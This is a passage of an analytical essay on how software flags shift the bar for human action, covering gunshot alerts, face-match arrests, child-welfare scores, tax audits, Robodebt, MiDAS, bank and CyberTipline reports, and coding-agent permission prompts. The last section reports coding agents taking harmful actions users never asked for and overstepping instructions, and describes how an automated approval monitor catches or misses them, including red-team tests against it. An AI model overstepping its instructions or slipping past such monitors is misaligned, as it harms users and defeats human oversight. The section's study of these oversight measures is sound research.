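A rough calculation suggests that police lost about as many arrests on 911 calls as they gained from alerts. If 2.2% of 70 daily alerts lead to an arrest, alerts produce about 1.5 arrests a day. An earlier draft, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023), gives an average of 73 urgent 911 calls per district each day, with an arrest in about 2% of them. Across 12 districts, a 9% fall in that rate means about 1.6 fewer arrests a day. These are citywide averages, so the match may be a coincidence. But counting only the arrests that followed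 alerts would miss the loss.

The two sets of arrests are also for different crimes. The 2023 draft reports that arrests after domestic battery calls fell by 14%, while the chance of an arrest after a gun-related call didn't change. Citywide, Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of gun victims. Officers also reached medical emergencies 69 seconds later, which matters because ambulance crews may have to wait for police before entering a dangerous scene. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that a district would need about 36% more officers to remove the arrival delays.

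### Do alerts lead to more stops and arrests?

Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether gunshot detection leads to heavier policing. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) found in *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* that stops and arrests in Chicago clustered near alerts in space and time, and clustered in the same way near 911 calls about gunfire. The pattern was mostly similar across racial groups, and the exceptions had no consistent direction. A summary of research in Chicago and Kansas City from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, reports no more enforcement after alerts than after 911 calls.

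The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, contends in *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology* that ShotSpotter increases police activity, that more than 90% of deployments appear useless, and that cities place the sensors disproportionately in Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

Both sides can be right because they count different things. Piza and colleagues compare what happens near an alert with what happens near a call. If an alert leads to as many stops as a call, and alerts double the number of gunfire responses, stops after gunfire reports will double too, unless alerts and calls often concern the same shots. Similarly, police may treat racial groups alike after each alert and still stop more people in the neighbourhoods with sensors. Chicago installed the sensors first in the districts with the most gun violence.

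The Chicago Office of Inspector General could link only 2.1% of ShotSpotter alerts to at least one documented stop. Those 1,056 alerts led police to stop 1,740 people. Officers patted someone down after 825 of the alerts and recovered a gun after 152. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the audit covered the police department's use of the tool, not how well the tool works, and that the data were incomplete.

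The records were incomplete because officers sometimes filed a stop under a different event number from the alert. The Inspector General's staff found 1,366 more stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter and read a sample of 72, of which 13 cited a specific alert. If the sample is typical, officers documented about 250 more stops linked to alerts, which would not change the overall finding much. Neither count includes stops that officers never documented.

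That sample also contains the best evidence here of a lower bar. In ten of the 72 reports, officers cited the number of alerts in the area as a reason to stop someone or pat him down, though they were not responding to any particular alert. In one case, officers driving past noticed something heavy in the hoodie pocket of a man who had raised his middle finger at them. They patted him down, citing the many alerts and gang activity nearby as grounds to believe it might be a gun, and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

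An officer who knows that guns are common in an area can reasonably be more suspicious of a bulge in a pocket there. US courts let police take an area's crime rate into account, though it can't justify a stop by itself. But most alerts never lead to evidence of a gun crime, so a large number of them is weaker evidence of gun crime in an area than it seems. The sample also doesn't show how many of these stops would not have happened without the alerts, since an officer could have written "high-crime area" on the same form before the sensors were installed. *Bang!*, a law review article, argues that officers shouldn't be able to use even a specific alert as grounds for suspicion.

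### Arrests that rest on a face match

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most similar, whom investigators might never have considered otherwise. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined what police do next. Reporters identified 75 American departments that use the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. In 23 departments, the records were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

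One of those people was Christopher Gatlin. A detective near St. Louis had a blurry image of a man who had assaulted a security guard. A hood and a surgical mask partly hid the man's face. The software returned several names, and the detective built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Eight months after the assault, officers showed photographs to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of it. He first pointed to another man, and an officer then steered him towards Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024.

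This investigation has one advantage over most evidence about the bar for action because the departments had put their bar in writing. The policy in St. Louis warned that matches "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", and most of the arrests the Post found broke a similar rule. Some officers also seem to have overrated the evidence. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

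But the investigation can't show how often this happens. The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, so one that made a single such arrest counts the same as one that made dozens. An earlier Washington Post article, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many of those ended in an arrest and how many of the arrests rested on a match alone. The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests nationwide, and a later count in the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* is higher, but nobody knows how many correct arrests there were for comparison. Police rarely disclose that they used the software, and only seven states explicitly required them to when the Post investigated.

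The investigation also doesn't show that facial recognition lowered the bar for arrests. Police made arrests on weak evidence long before this software existed. Mistaken witnesses have played a part in 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. To show that the software lowered the bar, a researcher would have to find out how often the same departments arrest someone on the word of one witness or an anonymous tip.

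Even if detectives don't lower their standards, the degree of resemblance they required before is not enough when a suspect comes from a search of a large database. Suppose only one innocent person in 10,000 looks enough like the man in a video to convince a witness. If a tip leads police to someone who looks that similar, the resemblance is strong evidence against him. But a search of the St. Louis database, which holds more than 250,000 mug shots, would find about 25 such people, at most one of whom is guilty.

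When facial recognition software has already matched a suspect, a witness who picks him out of a set of photographs adds less evidence than she seems to. The software chose him because he looks like the culprit, and the people in the other photographs look less like the culprit, so she may pick him even if he is innocent. The ACLU of Georgia links at least seven wrongful arrests to photo line-ups that followed a facial recognition match. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the suspect's photograph with the image of the culprit.

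A judge reviewing an arrest warrant request could apply a stricter standard only if she knows that software suggested the suspect. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who don't mention the software in a warrant request are in effect hiding the unreliable step in their investigation.

### Scoring calls to a child-protection hotline

When someone phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about possible child abuse or neglect, a worker must decide whether the county should investigate. To help with this decision, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20 since August 2016. It uses county records to predict whether the authorities will remove each child from home and whether someone will phone about the child again (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The worker sees the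 highest score for any child in the report.

If any child's removal score is at least 18, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval, but investigation becomes the default because dismissing the report now takes more effort than investigating it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, using 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice:

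| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that workers sent for investigation | about 45% | about 45% |
| The same, among reports that merited the "mandatory" label | 58% | 71% |
| Investigations that led to new services for the family | 18% | 21% |
| Investigations of families with an open case | 19% | 23% |
| Investigations that led to neither | 63% | 56% |

The county investigated about the same share of reports as before, probably because it was already investigating as many as its staff could handle. Workers chose more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of those with low or moderate scores. More of the investigations led to help for the family, so workers seem to have improved their choices without lowering the overall bar for investigating. The comparison has no control group, so other changes over the same period may explain some of these results.

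A software fault then showed how workers respond to wrong scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low, usually by a small amount. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those given that label by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss each one.

Workers were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be as good at spotting its mistakes.

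The wrong labels may still have caused some needless investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault for the earlier period, so they couldn't work out how often workers would have investigated the same kind of report without the label.

### A score that only the morning teams could see

A second study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), had something closer to a control group. In a large county in the western United States, teams of child-protection workers meet in the morning and the afternoon to decide which reports to investigate. From December 2021, only the morning teams could see a risk score, because of a technical limit. The study used this difference to estimate the score's effect, with about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023.

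The risk score did not increase investigations overall. Haim and Vaithianathan report that child-protection teams with access to it investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the others to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Their handling of high-risk reports did not generally change. The effects were small and faded with time, even as teams consulted the score more often.

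These results are less secure than the design suggests. The county's records from before the tool don't reliably show which session handled a report, so the researchers couldn't check how much the morning and afternoon teams already differed. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but that gap may have had nothing to do with the score. Haim and Vaithianathan are also inconsistent about low-risk reports. They mainly conclude that investigations of these families fell, but in one passage they attribute the overall result to a rise in those investigations.

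One result did suggest that the display itself could prompt action. The tool showed each score with a colour and a label, and the county deliberately didn't tell teams how to respond to any of them. Teams were more likely to investigate reports just above the line between "high" (orange) and "very high" (red) than reports just below it, and more likely to choose a formal investigation, although the predicted risk was almost the same. Investigations didn't rise at any of the other three colour boundaries. Like the bail recommendations in Kentucky, the red label seems to have influenced decisions beyond the information it carried.

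Other evidence on such scores is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in a similar setting, in which a risk score made decisions more accurate and reduced hospital-reported injuries to children. They also cite a study of several counties in one state, where using risk scores after the initial screening led to more investigations of poorer families in some counties and narrower gaps in others.

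### Why scores rearranged the work and alerts added to it

In Allegheny County, all reports competed for the same investigators, so when a high risk score moved one family up the list, another moved down and the total number of investigations stayed the same. A limited number of investigators protects people from additional interventions, even when a machine flags more and more reasons to intervene.

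Chicago's police also had a limited number of officers, but alerts automatically entered the queue at the top priority, and other callers waited. Alerts led to arrests about as often as the average urgent call did (2.2% against about 2%), so ignoring them all would have been wrong. Dispatchers could instead have ranked alerts and calls together, so that an alert for a single bang that nobody had phoned about waited behind a call about a battery in progress.

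A scoring tool could also increase the total number of investigations. If Allegheny hired enough staff to investigate every family with a score of 18 or more, and kept investigating as many other families as before, the same scores would lead to more investigations. The cutoff officials chose would then determine how many high-scoring families were investigated. If a government expands its capacity to act on everyone on its lists, capacity no longer limits the number of interventions, which makes mass detention from predictive lists possible.

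## What happens when software chooses whom to audit, accuse of fraud or report?

A tax office has a limited number of inspectors, so a longer list of suspicious returns should change whom it audits but not how many people it audits. Allegheny County's child protection staff was limited in the same way. An agency that sends debt notices automatically has no such limit, and neither does a company that passes its suspicions to someone else to investigate.

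### Inspectors' picks and an algorithm's

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment, begun the next year, in which a risk score was used to select about half of the audit programme. A firm's score rose when its records were inconsistent, for example when it declared lower sales than customs data and government payments implied. The score rose less when a firm looked unusual compared with similar firms, since an unusually low profit margin may only mean a bad year. The researchers chose a simple formula over machine learning, partly so that inspectors could understand it.

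Inspectors knew which cases they hadn't picked themselves. The head of the tax authority urged them to work through all their cases in a set order, but the experiment gave them no new incentive to do so. Between 2018 and 2020 they started the following shares of each kind:

| | On the programme | Started | Share started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits at the firm, inspectors' picks | 533 | 304 | 57% |
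| Full audits at the firm, algorithm's picks | 451 | 198 | 44% |
| Desk audits, inspectors' picks | 1,658 | 396 | 24% |
| Desk audits, algorithm's picks | 1,708 | 300 | 18% |

They also started 419 full audits and 2,071 desk audits that weren't on the programme, so being on it was neither necessary nor sufficient for an audit.

Those counts are preliminary. In a later paper, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers report that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Inspectors tended to choose larger firms, where the same rate of evasion is worth more money. A machine-learning algorithm would have detected only moderately more evasion, which the researchers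 attribute to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

The inspectors didn't lower their bar for the machine's proposals. They may have raised it, or they may have applied their usual standard to weaker cases. In the 2022 paper's data, among firms with no customs or government payment records, inspectors were 17 points less likely to start a full audit if the algorithm had picked the firm. Among firms with such records, the gap was only about one point, and the algorithm was better than the inspectors at finding evasion. Inspectors seem to have been more sceptical of the algorithm where its scores deserved less trust.

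### More suspects, the same number of audits

Algorithms have done better elsewhere, and can help an agency find more fraud with fewer inspections. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes Italian research in which replacing the least productive 10% of audits with an algorithm's choices raised detected evasion by 38%. In Paraguay, a risk algorithm for customs would cut the number of full inspections by about 70% and raise the share that find fraud from 18% to 73%. At those rates, customs officers who used to find 18 frauds in 100 inspections would find about 22 in 30.

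Good proposals may also lead to no extra action. In one Indian state, software accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent tax deductions, but the money the state collected did not rise significantly. Audit teams lacked the resources to follow up, and the software had learned from warning signs that didn't always amount to a violation the state could prosecute.

Even when the number of audits is fixed, the choice of algorithm affects who gets audited. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) studies this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, where audit rates at different incomes don't match rates of misreporting. It shows that, under some conditions, an agency that audits the same share of misreporters and the same share of accurate reporters at every income level must audit a group more often the more that group misreports. For example,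 an agency that audits 80% of misreporters and 10% of everyone else would audit 24% of a group in which one person in five misreports and 38% of a group in which two in five do. If it audits the second group less often than the first, at least one of those shares must differ between the groups. That might still be justified, and the paper examines whether differences in the cost of an audit explain the IRS pattern.

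An agency that audits only the returns its software flags will also never learn what the software misses. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) therefore treats IRS audit selection as a series of choices meant both to recover money now and to estimate noncompliance across the whole population. The International Growth Centre also recommends some random audits, because a model that learns only from past audits can inherit the biases of the people who chose them.

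### Robodebt: how averaging invents a debt

Inspectors have time for only so many audits, but software can send debt notices without an inspector. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system did this on a large scale. Both used automated rules rather than modern AI, so they are evidence about what happens when people are removed from the decision, not about how persuasive today's models are.

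Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the Department of Human Services took each person's income for the whole year from tax records and divided it by 26. It treated this average as the person's income in every fortnight and compared it with what they had reported. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

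Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, people on this benefit may earn A$150 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The system would calculate that she was overpaid by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights and bill her for A$2,275, though she owes nothing.

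Suppose a man earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits in the same 13 fortnights as the student, and reported no income. His yearly total, average and reports are identical to hers, but he does owe A$2,275. No stricter cut-off could separate the two, because they differ only in when they earned the money, and averaging removes that information. Averaging can also miss a real debt. Someone on benefits all year who hides three fortnights of work at A$1,000 each averages only A$115 a fortnight, so the system would find no debt, although he was overpaid A$1,275.

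Many people on benefits have uneven earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry, points out that averaging is especially bad for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask someone about their income. In Senegal, a mismatch could put a firm forward for an audit, but an inspector still had to find the evasion. Robodebt treated the mismatch as proof of a debt, in effect applying the bar for opening an inquiry to demands for money. Nobody in the department had to establish what the student earned in a given fortnight, so she had to show that the estimate was wrong.

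About 526,000 people received debt notices under the Robodebt scheme. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The government then announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based even partly on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises the commission's findings that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Albanese), the prime minister quoted the commission's statement that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", which describes the bar for action well.

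These totals don't give a false-alarm rate. The government cancelled the debts because the method was unlawful, and some people who received notices had probably been overpaid. The 526,000 cases also aren't all actions that averaging added, because the department would have pursued some overpayments without it.

### MiDAS: accusations without a reviewer

Michigan has better evidence on errors because the state reviewed many of its fraud findings. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in benefit claims. By August 2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Even if every unreviewed accusation was correct,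 39% of the total were false.

One cause of the false accusations was a fault in importing data, which meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. A person looking at the file might have noticed the gap, but the system ran for almost two years without active human oversight (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). A lawyer for the state disclosed in court that the state had also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims from up to six years before its launch (InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*). Rechecking years of old claims by hand would have taken far more staff time, so this is probably where the software added most to what the agency would otherwise have done.

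A second review, which ended in August 2017, covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of the findings, or 70%, and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)). This error rate is lower than the first review's because the two reviews covered different groups of cases. It is in some ways more disturbing, because an agency could easily have taken the lack of an appeal as a sign of guilt, when most of these people were innocent of fraud.

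Neither review shows how many people the agency would have accused without MiDAS, or how often its staff had been wrong before. A reversed fraud finding also doesn't prove that the agency had paid someone the right amount, because an honest mistake on a claim can lead to an overpayment without being fraud.

For almost two years, Michigan's software accused claimants without human review, so the problem there was not reviewers growing more lenient. Because accusations were approved by default, the rules set the only bar. A low bar was attractive to the agency because another notice took almost no effort, and even a wrong one could bring in money. A tax inspector who audits an honest firm wastes her time, but an agency that bills an honest claimant may collect a payment, and if it judges its software by the money recovered, it will count that wrongful payment as a success.

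Sending thousands of notices isn't always a mistake. In Ecuador, the tax authority identified firms that had claimed deductions through ghost firms, and the International Growth Centre reports that these firms paid back $20.6 million within three months. The evidence against them was much stronger than a fortnightly income estimated by dividing a yearly income by 26.

### When someone else has to investigate

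A bank that notices a suspicious transaction reports it to a government agency, which uses such reports to decide whom to investigate. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled what happens when the government fines banks that fail to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions that are less suspicious, so the agency receives more reports but less information.

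The bank's side of this fits in one line. Suppose that a report takes work worth r and that every unreported case of laundering leads to a fine D. With p as the chance that a transaction is criminal, the bank should report it when

p ≥ r / D

If r is $50 and D is $5,000, the bank reports anything with at least a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $500,000, that threshold falls to 0.01%. The same pressure makes a reviewer afraid to overrule a machine, but here another organisation has to do the extra work. Screening transactions with software also lowers r, so banks can give in to this pressure at less cost.

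A hypothetical bank has 10,000 transactions, 100 of them criminal, and the police have time to investigate 100 reports. The bank is equally good at telling criminal transactions from honest ones in both columns below (its d' is about 2.3), but in the second it reports transactions on weaker evidence.

| | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes reported | 50 | 90 |
| Honest transactions reported | 99 | 1,485 |
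| Share of reports that concern a crime | 34% | 6% |
| Crimes found if police pick 100 reports at random | 34 | 6 |

The lenient bank reports 40 more crimes, and the police solve 28 fewer.

To avoid this, the police have to require stronger evidence before they investigate. If they investigate only when a crime is more likely than not, the evidence beyond the report must now be 16.5 times as likely to come from a crime as from an honest transaction, instead of about twice as likely. This applies even if the reported transaction is exactly the same as one reported before the change.

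Much of the damage comes from the bank not telling the police which reports are strongest. The lenient bank's 1,575 reports include the 149 that the strict bank would have sent. If the lenient bank marked those as its strongest, the police could start with them and do as well as they would with those 149 alone. They do worse only if the reports arrive unmarked and they have no other way to rank them.

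Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't always dilute their reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspection may push a bank to look harder for suspicious transactions as well as to report on weaker evidence, and only weaker evidence dilutes the reports.

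### Child-safety reports that police can't use

Online platforms send far more reports than people could write. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material and some related crimes to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), when they become aware of them on their services. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Software finds many of the files by matching them against digital fingerprints of known images, so the same material is reported repeatedly. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos in that year's reports were unique.

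NCMEC sorts reports by whether they can help police take action. A "referral" usually identifies a user, includes the imagery and gives a possible location. An "informational" report has too little detail, or concerns an image that many people have already reported. NCMEC made more than 18.8 million referrals in 2025 and labelled more than 4.5 million reports informational. These counts add up to more than the year's total, so they don't give a reliable share for either category. More than 10% of the companies' reports contained too little information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC couldn't send them to a local police force.

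Amazon AI Services sent over 1.1 million reports of possible child sexual abuse material, which it had found by scanning data for training AI models. The reports contained no information about offenders or victims that police could use. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that "there's nothing then that can be done with those reports", according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon replied that, because of how it sources the data, it doesn't have the details an actionable report would need. McNulty said in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that other companies' AI-related reports did include such details.

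A report can be accurate and still be useless to police. Amazon may have been right about most of the images, and removing them from training data is worthwhile in itself. But whether a candidate is good depends on the action it is for, and these were candidates for deletion that arrived in a queue for criminal investigation. Amazon's reports also distort the statistics. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but apart from Amazon's, only about 182,000 involved offenders who had made, tried to make or possessed such material.

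The law's role came up in a New Mexico trial in March 2026. State officials described many of the tips from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the number of tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Takáts's model would predict this, though both sides in a lawsuit have reasons to exaggerate.

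More reports can also mean that companies are finding more real crimes. A law that took effect in 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. The next year, reports of trafficking rose by 323% and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC considers the new trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously had no duty to report.

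Whoever receives the reports has to be selective. About 1.9 million of the 2025 reports were traced to individual US states, more than 5,000 a day. NCMEC flagged roughly 53,000 reports worldwide, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. One year's figures can't show whether police now apply a stricter standard to reports than they used to. If they do, applying it to every report would penalise companies that send good ones, and might leave a child in danger because another company's software had filled the queue.

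A receiver can avoid that by treating senders differently. NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently lack substance, and its 2025 report names 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, for which more than half of the reports did not show where the offence took place. NCMEC says that reports from these three improved significantly in the first months of 2026 and led to more referrals that police could act on, or to notices asking hosting companies to remove the material.

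## What happens when coding agents propose more than people can review?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software largely by itself, reading files, running commands, testing the result and trying again. People can check its work at two points. While working, the agent may ask permission to run a single command, such as one that installs a package or deletes a folder. At the end, it submits its changes as a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to a project's code, and someone decides whether to merge it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these two decisions separately, although one developer may face both in one task.

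People approve nearly every command agents propose. They also review finished changes less thoroughly than they used to, at least at the company with the best records. There is little sign that projects accept agents' changes more readily than human ones, and some projects have become stricter.

### Why people approve almost every command

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

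The gap could also arise among careful users. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another way of doing the job, but she has little reason to reject a routine command. If 99% of commands are harmless, someone who approves 97% is refusing more than she needs to. She also has less information when judging a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with much more information.

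Users' settings are more worrying. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A user with such a setting approves every dangerous command it covers, however carefully she reads the remaining prompts. The 97% figure excludes these approvals because they never produce a prompt.

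*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to real incidents. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

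People who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention. Experienced Claude Code users turn it on more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some have probably switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, though others may just be tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that a tool shouldn't treat them as proof of what the user wants.

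### The planted-command experiment

To test how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The researchers also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which software decides whether each command may run:

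| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would also have added little as a backup to auto mode. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so their refusals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

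Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this drop if seeing many proposals lowered the bar for approval. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, those who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

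Even if longer sessions did cause the decline, a lower bar is only one possible reason. The others are that testers stopped reading or became worse at recognising danger. To tell these apart, one would need to know how often the same testers refused *harmless* commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they refused 3% of them early on, about the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts. The signal-detection model then gives a different prediction for each explanation:

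| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% |
| Late, with a lower bar but the same skill | 5% | 0.5% |
| Late, approving 71% of prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% |
| Late, with less skill but as many refusals of harmless commands | 5% | 3% |

Distinguishing 0.5% from 0.9% would take thousands of ordinary prompts, but a study of this size probably collected that many. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, covering both unsafe and legitimate actions. The experiment varied what the prompt showed, but not how many prompts people had already seen.

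The 13.6% figure is also a poor guide to how developers treat their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything they cared about, so they had less reason to refuse it. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, a change it had commercial reasons to want. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

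### Automated approval as a remedy

Designers also set the bar for software that approves commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic added a slower check that rechecks whatever the filter blocks, which cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

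The software's final error rates imply a d' of about 3.6, far above the 0.9 implied by the assumed figures for testers early in a session. The miss rate was measured on only 52 bad actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Few people seem to be that careful. Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

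Outside tests likewise suggest that such software is useful but fallible. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions the user had not authorised. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If software handled routine commands, people would see fewer prompts and a larger share of them would matter, which should make dangerous commands easier to catch.

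### Twice as many changes per reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

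The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these figures with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
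| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers covered many of those changes, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

Thinner review doesn't necessarily mean a lower bar, and the outcomes don't clearly show one. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. *Reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all changes. That share would probably have risen if reviewers had started to accept much worse code. But with three times as many changes, there were still about three times as many reverts. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain. They conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop.

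He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, and after the goal was announced they attracted about 9% more comments. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved changes just because AI wrote them. As the total number of changes grew, everyone's changes got less review, as we would expect if reviewers were struggling with the volume.

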